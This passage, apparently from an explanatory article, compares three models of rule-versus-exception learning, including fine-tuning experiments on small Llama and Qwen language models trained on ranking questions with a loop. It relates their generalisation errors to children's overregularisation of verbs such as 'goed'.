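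The penalty applies both to large ranks and to memory for individual pairs, and the learner has to compromise between them. If the ranks fall by exactly one per team outside the loop, the two extremes look like this:

| Team | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ranks | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Least use of memory | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

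In the first row, the ranks rise from D to F, which agrees with the exception but contradicts the two ordinary results in the loop. G also ranks above C, so the learner would get the new pair of C and G wrong. In the second row, C remains above G, and memory only has to determine the three results in the loop. The learner's ranks fall between those in the two rows. A stronger penalty or higher conjunctivity makes the ranks rise more steeply inside the loop, which can reverse the prediction for C and G.

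In the Rules-and-Facts model, a moderate penalty can improve performance on the rule but worsen it on the facts. Here, a stronger penalty can worsen both, because new pairs that span the loop differ systematically from the training pairs.

### The same mistakes in language models

Cheng and Lippl tested these predictions on four small language models, two from the Llama 3.2 family and two from Qwen3.5, with one to four billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on yes-or-no questions about which of two baseball teams, invented teams or poker hands would win. The models usually generalised to new pairs when the ranking was consistent. When it contained a loop, they still generalised, with one exception, to pairs on the same side of the loop, such as A and C. They were much less reliable on the loop itself and on pairs that spanned it, and some did worse than chance.

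The researchers then retrained only the last layer of each model with different penalties. As the penalty increased, accuracy fell faster for D against E and E against F than for the exception, F against D. Accuracy for C against G eventually dropped below 50% in some cases, while accuracy for A against C fell, but never below chance. These results match the theory, which is not very surprising because retraining one layer with a penalty is close to the procedure the equations describe.

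When fine-tuning updated all the weights of the two smallest models, adding teams outside the loop hindered generalisation more than lengthening the loop did, as the theory predicts. Low-rank adaptation restricts how the weights can change. Tightening this restriction often improved accuracy on the loop, although it should have acted like a stronger penalty. The theory therefore predicts the kinds of mistakes better than it predicts the effect of every training method.

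### Which parts of "goed" they reproduce

| Feature of children's errors | Sabatelli | Farné and colleagues | Cheng and Lippl |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule overrides exceptions in the training data | Partly, for a time | Yes, for some facts, if the penalty is strong enough | No, the exception survives and ordinary pairs near it suffer |
| Early success, relapse and recovery | Yes, though the early success may be luck | Not covered | Not covered |
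| Rarer exceptions suffer more | Yes | Not tested for individual facts | Not tested, as there is only one exception |
| Exceptions rarely spread to regular items | Not tested separately | Facts have no pattern to spread | No |

The Rules-and-Facts model comes closest to overregularisation, because a learner can see a fact in training and still apply the rule to it. Its equations describe the learner after training, so they cannot explain why a child says "went" before "goed". In Cheng and Lippl's ranking, the exception changes the answers for ordinary pairs, so the mistakes are closer to over-irregularisation, which is rare in children.

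None of the three models varies token frequency across individual exceptions, although frequency is one of the best predictors of which verbs children get wrong. Researchers could repeat some facts more often than others in the Rules-and-Facts model and calculate how many repetitions a fact needs to be memorised despite a given penalty. Tracking the model through training would also show whether it ever gets a fact right, then wrongly applies the rule to it, and later gets it right again.
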